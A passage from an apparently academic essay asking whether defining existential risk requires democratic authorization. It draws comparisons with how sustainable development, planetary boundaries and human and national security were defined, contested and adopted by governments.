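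A vote could not settle whether either of them should use the concept. Bostrom's definition would serve the hopes of the person who wants to settle the galaxy, but not the grandmother's concerns, whether or not a world assembly approved it. Critics who think the definition serves only a few people's concerns have a good reason to reject it, and no procedure for authorizing it would remove that reason.

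### From political to authorized

Defining existential risk could still be a political act even if this reply is right. Fischhoff, Watson and Hope used the phrase "political act" for definitions of risk in general. The third premise depends on the further claim that such acts require permission.

In ordinary politics, people don't need authorization to make proposals. A pamphlet calling for the abolition of the monarchy is political in every sense, since its author wants to change a country's values, its vote and eventually its constitution. Petitioners try to influence officials directly, and political parties often define terms such as "poverty" or "a fair wage" in their programmes. Requiring these people to get permission would be undemocratic, because citizens could then hear only the proposals that some authority had already approved.

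Party programmes are an especially close comparison. Even a party that hopes to govern everyone and has a very unrepresentative membership needs authorization only to take office. Until then, voters are deciding whether to give it power, and they can't decide well unless parties are free to say what they would do.

Writing about people is different from acting as their representative. Existential risk researchers write about all of humanity, including billions of people who will never read their work, but a pamphlet about world government does the same. Ord would need a mandate only if he claimed the right to commit people to something. If he claimed to report what humanity wants, he would need evidence, such as a good survey.

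Researchers also present themselves as experts, while everyone knows that a party is partisan. A reader may take a value judgment for a scientific finding because a professor wrote it. Researchers therefore have a stronger duty than pamphleteers to say which of their claims rest on evidence and which on values. Cremer and Kemp similarly want the field to distinguish risks that threaten people on almost any set of values from risks that are threatening only on a particular view of humanity's potential. Researchers can do this without asking anyone's permission.

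Finally, philosophers don't hold office, so it doesn't matter that citizens can't vote against them as they can against a party. Philosophers can gain influence over officeholders, but democracies usually deal with powerful private influence by requiring disclosure, limiting what money can buy, and making sure that opponents can reply. A newspaper owner may have to reveal his interests or sell one of his papers, but he doesn't have to win an election before publishing an editorial.

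The third premise is therefore false if it covers every kind of influence. It is much more plausible if it covers only power that other people can't escape by disagreeing. A law is the obvious example, since it applies to those who voted against it. There are several stages between a journal article and a law, and the same sentence can pass through all of them with its wording unchanged.

### From a proposal to a statute

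One way to compare these stages is to ask what happens to somebody who rejects the definition.

| Stage | What someone who rejects the definition faces |
|---|---|
| Proposal | An argument with its author |
| Standard usage | The trouble of explaining a different meaning each time |
| Grant criterion | The loss of money for work that doesn't fit |
| Official advice | A decision by officials who may never have heard of the alternatives |
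| Statute | Duties and perhaps penalties, whether or not they agree |

Anyone who proposes a concept should give readers reasons for it, be honest about the values involved, and answer serious criticism. Greaves does most of this when she says which of her definitions depend on extinction being bad. Authors can't be responsible for every later use of their words, but they should correct misunderstandings they could easily foresee.

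Standard usage has no single author, so the duties fall on the people who pass the term on. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly report Ord's one in six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. His figure covers more than extinction, so readers of those reports form a false belief about how likely they are to die. Journalists owe their readers the right definition, and Ord has a reason to repeat it whenever he gives the number. Teachers can make it easier to disagree by presenting several definitions, and journal editors can do so by accepting papers that use any of them.

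A funder that uses the definition as a grant criterion has to make it more exact. Cremer and Kemp list questions that the philosophers' definitions leave open, such as how much potential must be lost, how likely the loss must be to last, and how probable the whole event must be before the risk counts. A philosopher can leave these questions unanswered, but an applicant who loses a grant because of them deserves to know the answers. Private donors don't need a public vote, because they may spend their money on causes most people don't share, as religious charities do. But they owe applicants published criteria and a fair reading, and a donor that supplies most of a field's money should take particular care to fund some of its critics. A government agency that distributes tax money under the same criterion also has to answer to the legislature.

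People who advise officials have duties to them and to everyone the decision will affect. They should say which definition they used, whether another would change their recommendation, which options they left out, and who pays them. An adviser who recommends safety research over a pause in AI development, for example, should say whether that recommendation depends on the belief that a permanent halt would be a catastrophe. Before officials settle the question, they should also hear from advisers who reject that belief and from members of the public, for the reason the Chester dispute made clear.

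Only a statute clearly needs democratic authorization in the full sense. Legislators who write a definition into law decide on behalf of people who disagree with it, so they need a mandate from those people, a public vote, and a procedure that lets a later majority change the text. An agency that writes binding rules under the statute needs authority from the legislature and has to stay within it. If legislators copied the definition from Bostrom's 2002 paper word for word, they would need authorization to make it law, but Bostrom still would not have needed permission to write the paper.

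## How experts and the United Nations defined sustainability

Governments usually meet a concept after scholars have already defined it. The history of "sustainable development" is partly different, because in 1983 the member states of the United Nations set up a commission to work on it. The phrase resembles "humanity's long-term potential" in being about what people now alive owe to those who come later, and in being vague about what that is. Four questions help to compare the two:

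1. Who wrote the definition?
2. What mandate did they have?
3. What did the definition change?
4. Who could contest it?

### From a conservation plan to a UN mandate

The phrase "sustainable development" was in use before any government asked for a definition. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include states and private organizations, prepared the *World Conservation Strategy* (1980) with advice and money from the UN Environment Programme and the World Wildlife Fund. The STEPS Centre's *The World Conservation Strategy* mentions a common view that the concept of sustainable development first appeared in IUCN's strategy. That strategy had three objectives, all concerning living things: to maintain essential ecological processes, to preserve genetic diversity, and to use species and ecosystems sustainably.

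The mandate came three years later, in the UN General Assembly's *Process of preparation of the Environmental Perspective to the Year 2000* (1983). This resolution asked the Secretary-General to appoint the chair and vice-chair of a special commission, who would then choose the other members. At least half had to come from developing countries. The commission would propose "long-term environmental strategies for achieving sustainable development", and its report would not bind governments.

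The Assembly used the phrase without explaining it and never asked the commission to define it. The closest it came was asking for help to define "shared perceptions of long-term environmental issues". So even here, the commission had no explicit permission to define the term that made it famous, though it needed a definition to give the advice it was authorized to give.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Many of the governments represented there in 1983 had never won a free election, so the commission's mandate from states was weaker than a mandate from their people would have been.

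### The Brundtland Commission

The Secretary-General chose Gro Harlem Brundtland, a Norwegian party leader and former environment minister, to chair the World Commission on Environment and Development. Its 1987 report, *Our Common Future*, lists 23 members, including one who left in 1986 and the head of the secretariat. Thirteen came from developing countries, counting China and Saudi Arabia. The members served as individuals and did not represent their governments.

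This group was far more geographically varied than the three philosophers who defined existential risk, but it was still an elite in Landemore's sense, a group that a random draw would be unlikely to produce. Most members had been ministers, ambassadors or heads of large institutions, and one was president of the International Court of Justice. Only three of the 23 members were women. A random draw of that size from a half-female population would include three or fewer women about once in 4,000 attempts.

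The Commission also had to consult others. It held public hearings on five continents, in cities including Jakarta, São Paulo, Harare and Moscow, and received over 800 written submissions totalling more than 10,000 pages. It showed its preliminary conclusions to a committee of governments. Eight rich countries provided its initial funding, and later donors included Cameroon, Chile and two American foundations, Ford and MacArthur.

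The Commission printed some of the testimony in its report. A speaker in Nairobi blamed spreading deserts and hunger on Africa's rulers and asked the Commission not to overlook human rights. A group of American organizations told the hearing in Ottawa that people working on development had not yet agreed on what "sustainable development" meant. These quotations show that critics could speak, but not how much they influenced the report. The members wrote the final text themselves, and Brundtland says in her foreword that each of them would have chosen different words if writing alone.

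### The 1987 definition and its gaps

The Commission defined sustainable development as meeting present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". It added that the essential needs of the world's poor should have "overriding priority", and that the environment's ability to meet needs has limits, which depend on technology and on how societies are organized.

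The Commission's wording raises the same difficulty as Ord's definition of existential risk, since it protects an ability without specifying what the ability is for. The Commission acknowledged this, writing that "perceived needs are socially and culturally determined" and that interpretations of sustainable development would vary. Like Ord, it used the word "potential", describing sustainable development as a process that enhances "current and future potential to meet human needs and aspirations".

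A government could also satisfy the definition in very different ways. The Commission calculated how long a typical poor country would take to reduce the share of its people in poverty from 50% to 10%. If income per person grew by 3% a year, it would take 24 years with the distribution of income unchanged, or 18 years if the government redistributed a quarter of the richest fifth's additional income to the rest of the population. The Commission recommended both growth and redistribution, but someone who accepts its one-sentence definition can reject either.

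This openness helped governments with conflicting interests to accept the phrase. In December 1987 the General Assembly followed up its earlier mandate with a resolution, *Environmental Perspective to the Year 2000 and Beyond*. In 1992 more than 170 governments met at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. According to EBSCO's reference article on the Commission's report, the summit firmly established sustainable development as a "worthy universal goal". The Rio Declaration uses the term repeatedly without defining it. States did define the narrower term "sustainable use" in the Convention on Biological Diversity, a binding treaty opened for signature at the same summit.

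By then conservationists had proposed the phrase, governments had taken it up, a commission had explained it, and states had endorsed it. These are most of the steps from a proposal to a law. The mandate came only when governments took up the phrase, and they would have had nothing to authorize if the conservationists had waited for permission.

### Weak and strong sustainability

Economists soon disagreed about what a generation must leave behind for the next one to meet its needs. They distinguish produced capital, such as machines and buildings, from natural capital, such as forests, fish stocks and a stable climate. Weak sustainability allows produced capital to replace natural capital as long as the total doesn't fall, while strong sustainability requires some natural capital to be preserved no matter how much a society builds.

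Suppose an island has a forest worth 60, and buildings and machines worth 40. The islanders cut down most of the forest and invest the proceeds.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | 60 | 10 |
| Buildings and machines | 40 | 95 |
| Total | 100 | 105 |

The islanders have acted sustainably by the weak standard, because their grandchildren will inherit more than they did. A defender of strong sustainability will ask what the forest did. If it held the soil in place and kept the springs running, a factory can't replace it, and the total of 105 doesn't show a loss that the grandchildren cannot repair. The weak standard can allow for some of this by putting a higher price on the forest. But someone has to set that price, and no finite price will be high enough if the forest is irreplaceable.

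The Commission took both positions, for different resources. It allowed countries to use up minerals and fossil fuels if acceptable substitutes would be ready in time. It also wrote that extinct species are not renewable, and that, at a minimum, development must not endanger the natural systems that support life on earth.

Finance ministries, statisticians and regulators chose between the two standards for particular purposes, often without presenting this as a choice about what "sustainability" means, and nobody chose for the whole world. The World Bank's measure of adjusted net saving subtracts the depletion of natural resources from a country's saving and adds spending on education, so a country can make up for an exhausted mine by spending more on schools. Norway has similarly invested much of its oil revenue in a fund of shares and bonds. But governments phased out the chemicals that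 destroy the ozone layer, rather than letting manufacturers keep making them and invest in something else of equal value.

Brundtland's mandate therefore left the most important dispute about the definition unsettled. People with less public mandates took it up, and most of them worked in offices that held no hearings.

### The Sustainable Development Goals

States played a larger part in writing the Sustainable Development Goals, which they adopted in 2015. A General Assembly working group, with 30 seats shared among 70 countries, drafted most of the text, and all 193 member states then negotiated the final version. It has 17 goals, on subjects from hunger to the oceans, and 169 narrower targets.

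The UN also ran a survey called MY World, in which over seven million people chose the six most important issues to them from a list of 16. Education came first and action on climate change came last, but climate change still got its own goal. Negotiators had good reasons not to treat the survey as a vote, since people chose whether to take part and a few countries supplied a large share of the answers. The survey therefore informed the negotiators but didn't bind them, and someone at the UN had already decided which 16 issues people could choose from.

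Statisticians from national statistical offices then drew up over 200 indicators of progress, which the General Assembly adopted in 2017. Some of their choices reopened the argument about natural capital. One indicator for the goal on land ecosystems is the share of a country's land covered by forest, and the standard definition of forest includes timber plantations. A country that replaces an ancient forest with a eucalyptus plantation therefore scores the same on this indicator as one that leaves the forest alone. Other indicators may pick up some of the damage. Very few of the people who took part in the survey would have known that there was a choice about whether to count plantations as forest.

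### A safe operating space for humanity

The planetary boundaries are a closer parallel to existential risk, because no public body asked for them. In 2009 Johan Rockström, then director of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, and 28 other scientists identified nine processes that keep the earth habitable, such as the climate, the ozone layer and the supply of fresh water. They proposed numerical limits for seven of them. Together the limits define a "safe operating space for humanity".

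*Democratising planetary boundaries* (Pickering and Persson, 2019) explains how these limits combine facts with values. Some of the processes have thresholds that exist regardless of what anyone wants, such as the temperature at which an ice sheet melts. The scientists set each boundary at a "safe" distance from a threshold or a dangerous level, and what counts as safe depends on how much risk people will accept. In 2009 the scientists put the climate boundary at 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the bottom of an uncertainty range that ran up to 550. Someone with the same evidence and more tolerance for risk could have chosen 450.

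The scientists called their approach conservative and risk-averse. They used the Holocene, the period of roughly 11,700 years in which people developed farming and cities, as their baseline because no other conditions are known to have supported large human societies.

The UN, the OECD and others discussed planetary boundaries in their reports. But as Pickering and Persson recount, the idea appeared in drafts of both the 2012 follow-up to Rio and the 2015 goals, and states dropped it from the final texts. One objection was that boundaries implied limits on the growth of poorer countries. Governments still agreed on particular limits, including one on warming. The US Congress was similarly selective about existential risk, writing extinction into law but leaving out humanity's potential.

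### The charge of a power grab

The democratic criticism began with a 2013 article by Melissa Leach, then director of the STEPS Centre at Sussex University. She had just attended a UN expert meeting on the future development goals, and she worried that talk of hard limits encouraged "clear single goals and solutions" and left little room for uncertainty, while local people were still debating which future they wanted.

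Roger Pielke Jr., who studies science policy, made a harsher accusation in the Breakthrough Institute's *Planetary Boundaries as Power Grab*. His best evidence was a 2011 article in which Will Steffen, Rockström and Robert Costanza wrote that an institution with authority above individual countries would eventually have to enforce the boundaries, as "the global referee on the planetary playing field". Pielke also argued that the ranking of values harmed people in poor countries. These countries may need more fossil fuel in the short term to supply energy, and their people must wait for it if the boundaries always come first.

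The replies came quickly. According to the STEPS Centre's *Democracy in the Anthropocene?*, Leach had been writing about one UN process and had not claimed that the concept or its authors were undemocratic. Victor Galaz, a political scientist at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, told Pielke that no single political philosophy lay behind the boundaries and that "there is no power grab".

Galaz is right that many people used the boundaries without wanting a referee. But three of the scientists, Steffen, Rockström and Costanza, had asked for one in print, so Pielke didn't invent the ambition. Their article supports both sides. As Pickering and Persson quote it, it calls the boundaries "non-negotiable" but also describes a boundary's position as "a normative judgment", which science informs but which depends mostly on how people perceive risk. If the second statement is true, people can reasonably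 negotiate where to put a boundary, but not physical facts such as when the ice melts.

The scientists also argued in their defence that societies stay free to choose their own path inside the safe space. Pickering and Persson answer that the size of the space is a question of fairness. Letting the world warm by 2°C instead of 1.5°C, for example, is likely to hurt poor countries more than rich ones.

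### Separate boundaries and targets

Pickering and Persson want scientists to keep proposing boundaries and governments to negotiate "planetary targets." They take the idea from air pollution control. Scientists estimate a critical load, the most pollution an ecosystem can take without harm. Governments then agree on a target load, which may be higher or lower, because they also have to consider cost and what other countries will accept. The temperature limits in the Paris Agreement are targets in this sense.

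Under this proposal, a scientist may not only describe the options but also warn that a level of risk is unacceptable, provided that she explains how she chose that level. Citizens and officials can ignore the warning or question the level she chose, since Pickering and Persson want experts, officials and the public to discuss both boundaries and targets repeatedly, with each discussion informing the next.

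This proposal is more specific than the general division between experts who advise and elected bodies who decide, because it gives the two kinds of limit different names. If a government chooses a target weaker than the scientists' boundary, readers can see the difference and ask why. The proposal is also partly a concession from inside the original group, since Persson was one of the 29 authors in 2009. It leaves many questions open, including who would organize worldwide discussions about risk and what scientists should do if the public tells them that their boundary is too cautious.

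The latest assessment suggests how hard it is to separate a warning from an instruction to act. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) says that humanity has breached seven of the nine planetary boundaries and that "we have to act now". More than 60 scientists contributed, according to *Erde am Limit* (2026), from the research association Leibniz-Gemeinschaft. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) reports that the assessment uses 13 measurements and puts four of the seven in a high-risk zone, including climate change and the loss of living nature. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles remain within the global limits.

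In 2009 the scientists counted three breaches. The count has since risen to seven, partly because conditions worsened and partly because definitions changed. Ocean acidity, for example, did grow, and it crossed its boundary in 2025. But the scientists used to measure fresh water by how much people consumed, which was within the safe zone. In 2023 they began to measure how far rivers and soil moisture had departed from pre-industrial conditions, and by that measure humanity had crossed the boundary long before. The new measure may well be better, but a newspaper reader who sees the count go up will probably think only that the planet got worse, much as the number of AIDS cases in 1993 could have suggested a wave of infections.

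The geographer Noel Castree observes that Rockström's argument for a more equal world order doesn't follow from research on planetary boundaries. It is a judgment about justice, and readers should assess it as one.

### The four questions for existential risk

| Case | Who wrote it | Mandate | What it changed | Who could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable development, 1987 | A commission of 23, mostly senior officials | From UN member states, to propose strategies | The language of treaties and national policy | Governments, and the public at hearings |
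| Sustainable Development Goals, 2015 | Governments, with statisticians choosing indicators | From the governments themselves | What countries measure and report | Governments; the public only indirectly |
| Planetary boundaries, 2009 | 29 scientists | None | Research, reports and drafts of UN texts | Other scientists in print; states by leaving it out |
| Existential risk, 2002 to 2020 | Three philosophers | None | A research field and some funders' thinking; laws use other definitions | Other scholars in print; states by defining it differently |

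Existential risk is similar to the planetary boundaries in the mandate behind it and in who could object to it. In both cases, a small group of experts proposed a standard for all of humanity, some of them recommended powerful global institutions, and governments adopted only the parts they wanted. Neither group needed a mandate to publish. The stronger complaint is that both groups sometimes presented a choice about values as a discovery.

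Pickering and Persson's remedy could be applied to extinction fairly easily. Researchers could estimate the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens and say what level they consider unacceptable, and a legislature could then set its own limit. The remedy is harder to apply to the rest of the definition. The planetary boundaries protect conditions that people have already lived in, so citizens can see what is at stake by looking at the last few thousand years. Nobody has experienced what Bostrom calls technological maturity, and nobody could tell from present measurements how far humanity is from losing it. A witness at a hearing could describe her hopes for such a future, but she could not testify about what she had seen, as the speaker in Nairobi did.

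The Brundtland Commission's way of handling disagreement may not work for existential risk either. It left "needs" vague, so countries could interpret the word differently, with one converting its oil into shares while another kept its forests. Some disputes about humanity's potential can't be settled separately by each country. If one country created beings that replaced *Homo sapiens* everywhere, people elsewhere would lose the different future they wanted. A permanent worldwide ban on the necessary technology would also bind the people who wanted to use it.

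## How states and scholars defined security

Governments already cared about security when scholars began to redefine the word, which then stood for armies, secret services and a large share of public spending. Some writers have since tried to extend it to hunger and disease, and others to the survival of humanity.

### A name for almost any policy

In the early years of the Cold War, American politicians and scholars often said that national security required the policies they wanted. The political scientist Arnold Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, warned that the phrase might let everyone give "whatever policy he favors" an attractive and possibly deceptive name. Supporters of the St. Lawrence Seaway, a mainly economic shipping project, stressed its value for defence in wartime, while some opponents stressed that an enemy could attack it.

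Wolfers started from the journalist Walter Lippmann's definition, that a nation is secure to the extent that it doesn't have to sacrifice its core values to avoid war and can defend them by winning one. The definition leaves open which values are core. Most nations include their independence and territory, but some have also used their power to protect foreign investments, rank or special privileges. Wolfers thought the survival of the major powers had rarely been at stake, despite what their leaders told the public.

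The term "national security" also leaves open how much security a nation should seek, and by what means. More protection usually means giving up something else that people value, such as lower taxes or better social benefits. Complete protection would require world domination, and Wolfers expected the dangers to reappear inside the resulting empire. The French and President Wilson both sought security in 1919, but by different means. The French wanted to keep Germany militarily powerless, while Wilson put more hope in treating the Germans fairly, so that they would have less reason to attack again.

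Wolfers thought the phrase "national security" had some meaning, since people roughly understand a complaint that their government neglects national security, but he wanted those who used it to be specific. He also pointed out that anyone who tells a nation to put security first is making a moral judgment, because the nation will have to give up other things.

Like "core values", "humanity's long-term potential" leaves open what should be protected. Someone who wants to protect the chance of settling other star systems, as well as human survival, has added to the things worth making sacrifices for. David Baldwin later observed that unclear concepts make it hard for policy-makers to tell one policy from another.

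### Human security

In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver recalls that observers in the mid-1980s often complained that people used the concept of security far more than they examined it. Within a few years, he adds, so many scholars were examining it that offering another account was almost embarrassing.

The UN Development Programme's *Human Development Report 1994*, written by a team under the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq, argued that most people feel insecure because they worry about daily life, not because they fear a worldwide catastrophe. It defined human security as safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, and protection from sudden and harmful disruptions of daily life. It grouped these threats under seven headings: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political security.

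Governments adopted the phrase "human security" before they agreed on its meaning. Canada emphasized freedom from fear, meaning protection from violence, and linked it to its campaigns for a treaty against landmines and an international criminal court. Japan gave more weight to freedom from want. It paid for a UN trust fund that supported work on poverty and health, and backed a commission led by Sadako Ogata, a former UN refugee chief, and the economist Amartya Sen.

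In *Human Security: Paradigm Shift or Hot Air?* (2001), the political scientist Roland Paris argued that the concept of human security was too vague for research or policy. He objected that a list covering nearly every kind of harm doesn't help a minister choose between clinics and peacekeepers, or a researcher decide what to study. Scholars who tried to shorten the list, he wrote, had given no good reason for preferring some values to others. He thought the vagueness suited the governments and charities that promoted human security, because it let them work together without settling their differences. He still thought the phrase could name a branch of research on dangers to individuals and groups instead of states.

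At a UN summit in 2005, heads of state and government promised to discuss and define human security in the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted a definition without a vote in September 2012, in resolution 66/290. The resolution describes human security as an approach to help states deal with "widespread and cross-cutting challenges to the survival, livelihood and dignity of their people". It covers both freedom from fear and freedom from want, so neither Canada nor Japan had to give up its own definition.

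This mandate was stronger than the Brundtland Commission's because governments had explicitly agreed to write a definition. But the resolution came 18 years after the experts' proposal, and it didn't answer Paris's objection, since a minister still can't use it to decide whether to fund a clinic or peacekeepers.

The states did add limits, because some governments had feared that others would use human security as an excuse to invade them. The resolution separates human security from the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other countries may step in when a state fails to protect its people from atrocities. It also rules out force and coercion and leaves the main role to each government. These limits protect small countries from powerful ones, but they do much less for people endangered by their own government, which stays in charge of their human security.

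### Securitization step by step

While officials were deciding what security should include, a group of scholars known as the Copenhagen School asked what people achieve by calling something a security issue. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out their answer in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Calling something a matter of security, they argued, is a speech act, an action that someone performs by speaking, as when a person makes a promise. They called the process securitization. Taureck (2006), in *Securitization theory and securitization studies*, gives a short account of it, which one can lay out in four steps:

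1. Somebody speaks. In theory anyone can, but in practice it takes power and standing to be heard.
2. The speaker claims that something valuable, such as a state or a people, faces a threat to its existence. The theory's term for the valuable thing is the "referent object".
3. An audience accepts the claim. Until it does, the speaker has only made a "securitizing move".
4. The issue leaves normal politics, and the speaker or others take emergency measures that the usual rules would not have allowed.

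The American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 fits this pattern. The Bush administration presented terrorism as a threat to the nation, and Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks. Only one senator voted against it. Cremer and Kemp note that the act allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them.

Scholars disagree about the audience's role. According to Gad and Petersen (2011), in *Concepts of politics in securitization studies*, some critics read securitization theory as if a leader could create an emergency simply by declaring one. Wæver insists that speaker and audience create the emergency together. Other researchers focus more on the routines of officials, who can make exceptional practices normal without any dramatic speech. If these researchers are right, looking only for a speech and a vote will miss some cases.

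Wæver mostly regards securitization as a failure of normal politics and prefers to move issues back into ordinary debate. But the theory doesn't imply that every claim of a threat is false. If an asteroid really were heading for the earth, an astronomer who persuaded a government to suspend its usual rules in response would still have securitized it.

The theory's standard description of an existential threat closely resembles the definitions of existential risk. In that description, a speaker warns that unless we deal with the threat, nothing else will matter, because we will not be here or will not be free to respond in our own way. Extinction and unrecoverable dystopia are the same two outcomes on a larger scale. So a philosopher who calls something an existential risk has supplied much of the second step. The rest depends on who repeats the claim, who believes it, and what they then do.

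### The analyst's share of responsibility

The Copenhagen School also divided security into five sectors (military, political, economic, societal and environmental). In *Observers or Advocates?* (1999), Johan Eriksson objected that scholars who divide security this way spread the language of security to new subjects while claiming only to observe how politicians use it. By the school's own theory, calling the environment a security issue helps to make it one. Wæver replied in *Securitizing Sectors?* (1999).

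Taureck reports that Wæver acknowledged that his own writing might help to securitize an area. She still considers most moral criticism of the theory misplaced, because critics ask what security should do, while the theory is meant to explain what it does. Analysts can argue for or against a particular case separately, in what Wæver calls securitization studies.

Taureck's reply shows that describing securitization does not mean endorsing it, but this doesn't remove Eriksson's worry, which is about the description's effects. A journalist who accurately reports that a bank is short of cash may cause a run on it, even if she only meant to inform her readers. She may still be right to publish, but she should choose her words with that risk in mind. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, adds that a framework focused on dominant voices may help leave power "where it is".

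Existential risk researchers can rely on Taureck's defence even less, since many of them want governments to act. When Bostrom lists worldwide surveillance among the policy implications of an article, he takes part in security politics as well as studying it. He therefore has a reason to say which safeguards his proposal would need and what evidence would show that nobody should adopt it.

### Emergency powers in humanity's name

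Cremer and Kemp worry that existential risk would be an ideal excuse for what they call the Stomp Reflex, in which governments use emergency powers to reassert their authority. Greater fear can justify more extreme measures, and no fear is greater than that of human extinction.

Their main evidence comes from nuclear weapons. The prospect of sudden war led the United States to build up unprecedented military secrecy and to give the president alone the power to launch its missiles. They also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. This finding is only suggestive, because badly run governments may both claim more powers and protect people less well.

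The nuclear case shows how far a democracy will go when it believes its survival is at stake. But the United States took these steps for the sake of national security, decades before Bostrom defined existential risk, so states evidently don't need the newer concept to find reasons for emergency rule.

Some of Bostrom's own proposals support Cremer and Kemp's concern more directly. The worldwide surveillance he describes could take the form of a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. In his 2002 paper, he also argued that if a state merely decides to develop a technology that could destroy the biosphere, others should treat the decision as an act of aggression, which could justify a pre-emptive attack. Cremer and Kemp fear that somebody else could exploit the field's reasoning, as Stalin exploited Marx's, but they don't accuse most people in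 the field of wanting a police state.

Hobson and Corry examine what happens when people combine existential risk with the language of security. They begin with the word "humanity". People who spoke for humanity in the past often left others out, for instance by classing them as savages who belonged to nature. Even when the word includes everyone, it can hide large differences in who causes a danger and who suffers from it. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* makes a similar point about suicide bombings, which politicians call a global threat although some people have much more reason to fear them than others. It suggests asking who is being secured, from what, and by whom.

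Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and looming, like an army at the border, while a risk may be a distant possibility. A government can end its emergency measures when the army withdraws, but the risk of extinction never falls to zero. Measures against it could therefore continue indefinitely and spread to anything that might increase the risk, including scientific research.

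Finally, Hobson and Corry doubt that "security" can be separated from its history. Its modern form developed from around 1940, as governments replaced ministries of war with institutions of national security. Applying it to the whole planet might spread the habits of those institutions and give power to a "global security elite". They present this as a danger and don't claim it has already happened.

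### The case for existential security

Hobson and Corry were responding to Nathan Sears (2020), whose article is also called *Existential Security*. Ord uses that phrase for a condition in which existential risk is very low, while Sears uses it for an approach to policy that would protect humankind from man-made dangers that could cause the collapse of civilization or human extinction.

Sears thinks governments already have a framework for dangers to survival, national security, but that it protects the nation when it should protect humanity. Pursuing national security can also make dangers to humanity worse. If one country builds more nuclear weapons to feel safer, its rivals may do the same, which would make a war more destructive for everyone. Wolfers described this problem as the security dilemma. Sears would have states and global institutions plan over generations and rely on mutual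 restraint and resilience as well as their other capabilities.

This proposal is quite different from freedom tags. Lewis-Jones, who also writes about existential security, likewise favours "common security" among the great powers to lower the risk of nuclear war. Both proposals support the reply that naming a threat does not prescribe emergency measures. A doctor who tells a patient that his illness could kill him may recommend an operation, a pill or a change of diet. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) similarly describes securitization as making a particular policy *possible*.

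Governments have answered some of these dangers by ordinary means. After the United States tried to prolong the monsoon during the Vietnam War, states agreed in the 1970s to ban the hostile use of weather modification. Cremer and Kemp think the treaty discouraged further research. The 2022 American law on existential risk created no emergency powers.

Even if a danger could end humanity, suspending the rules to prevent it is justified only if the danger is close, the measures would work, no milder ones would be enough, and the people who receive the new powers are likely to give them back. Critics can dispute any of these conditions without denying the danger. In a crisis, though, officials may act before the conditions have been debated. People who accept that failure would end humanity also tend to see any harm from the measures as small by comparison.

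The choice of definition affects this reasoning. Suppose, with invented figures, that a surveillance system would lower the chance of extinction this century by 0.1 percentage points but has a 0.5% chance of leading to permanent tyranny. If a government counts only extinction, the system lowers existential risk, but under Ord's definition, which also counts the tyranny, it raises the risk by about 0.4 points. The broad definition that Cremer and Kemp criticize therefore provides a reason to oppose permanent emergency rule that the narrow one does not.

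The broad definition also has a danger that the narrow one lacks. If permanent stagnation is an existential catastrophe, a politician can present people who want to ban a technology as a threat to humanity. Something similar has happened with climate policy. *Our way of life is not up for negotiation!* (Corry and McLaren, 2023) describes a discourse that treats measures against climate change as the existential threat because they endanger ways of life that depend on fossil fuels.

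### Where the comparison with security fails

The four questions about authorship, mandate, effects and opposition have these answers for security:

| Case | Who wrote it | Mandate | What it changed | Who could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security, from the 1940s | Officials, without one agreed text | Their public offices | Armed forces, budgets and secrecy | Voters, legislators and courts, as far as secrecy allowed |
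| Human security, 1994 | A team at the UN Development Programme | To write a report, not to define security for states | Aid projects and some countries' foreign policy | Scholars and governments |
| Human security, 2012 | UN member states | Their own, after a promise in 2005 | The UN's common understanding, with force ruled out | Governments, during negotiations |
| Existential security, 2020 | Sears | None | Academic debate | Other scholars |

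Existential risk most closely resembles human security in 1994, when experts had proposed the concept and a few governments were beginning to use it. But Haq's team were redefining "security", a word that already came with ministries, budgets and legal powers. They hoped to redirect some of the money governments spent on arms. An official who accepts that hunger is a security problem may gain access to that money, and a general may decide that hunger is now a military responsibility.

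In 2002, no government ministry was responsible for "existential risk". The philosophers' definition could stay in journals for years without giving anyone the power to arrest or spy on people. It becomes more dangerous when officials who already have such powers adopt it. Critics could then persuade every philosopher to drop technological maturity from the definition without reducing the security services' powers.

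A security institution can also take over a subject and change it. The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, a few months after the prime minister's office first acknowledged that AI might pose an existential risk. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security, without revising any philosopher's definition of existential risk.

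Governments also had a strong reason to negotiate about human security, because they feared other states would use the concept against them. Bostrom's definition of existential risk has not yet given them such a reason, since any state that dislikes it can ignore it.

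## What democratic authorization of a definition would require

When UN member states defined human security in 2012, they at least represented countries. No international body has defined existential risk. People who want more democratic control over the term could be asking for several different things.

### Four forms of public control

Suppose a government research agency wants to fund work on existential risk and needs a definition to sort the applications. The public could control that definition in four ways:

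- **Authorization:** Before the agency starts, parliament instructs it to write a definition and sets limits on what it may cover.
- **Accountability:** A year later, a parliamentary committee questions the agency's director about the definition and can order a new one or cut the budget.
- **Participation:** Members of the public sit down with the staff and help to write the text.
- **A standing chance to contest:** Anyone can object at any time, and the agency must publish a reply and change the wording if the objection is sound.

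Any of these can exist without the others. A parliament can authorize a definition that no ordinary citizen helped to write, and a charity can invite its clients to write one without asking parliament. Activists successfully contested the CDC's proposed definition of AIDS, getting three illnesses added to it, although they had not appointed the agency's officials and could not dismiss them.

Scholars can already contest Bostrom's definition by publishing criticism, as Cremer and Kemp did. This option is less useful to people without university posts, or to researchers who expect to lose a grant if they criticize it. Participation also depends on who is invited. *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) describes a collaborative exercise about the future of the field, but the participants came from the global risk community, not the general public.

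Authorization is the hardest of the four to arrange, because someone must first work out whose permission to ask for.

### Whose permission

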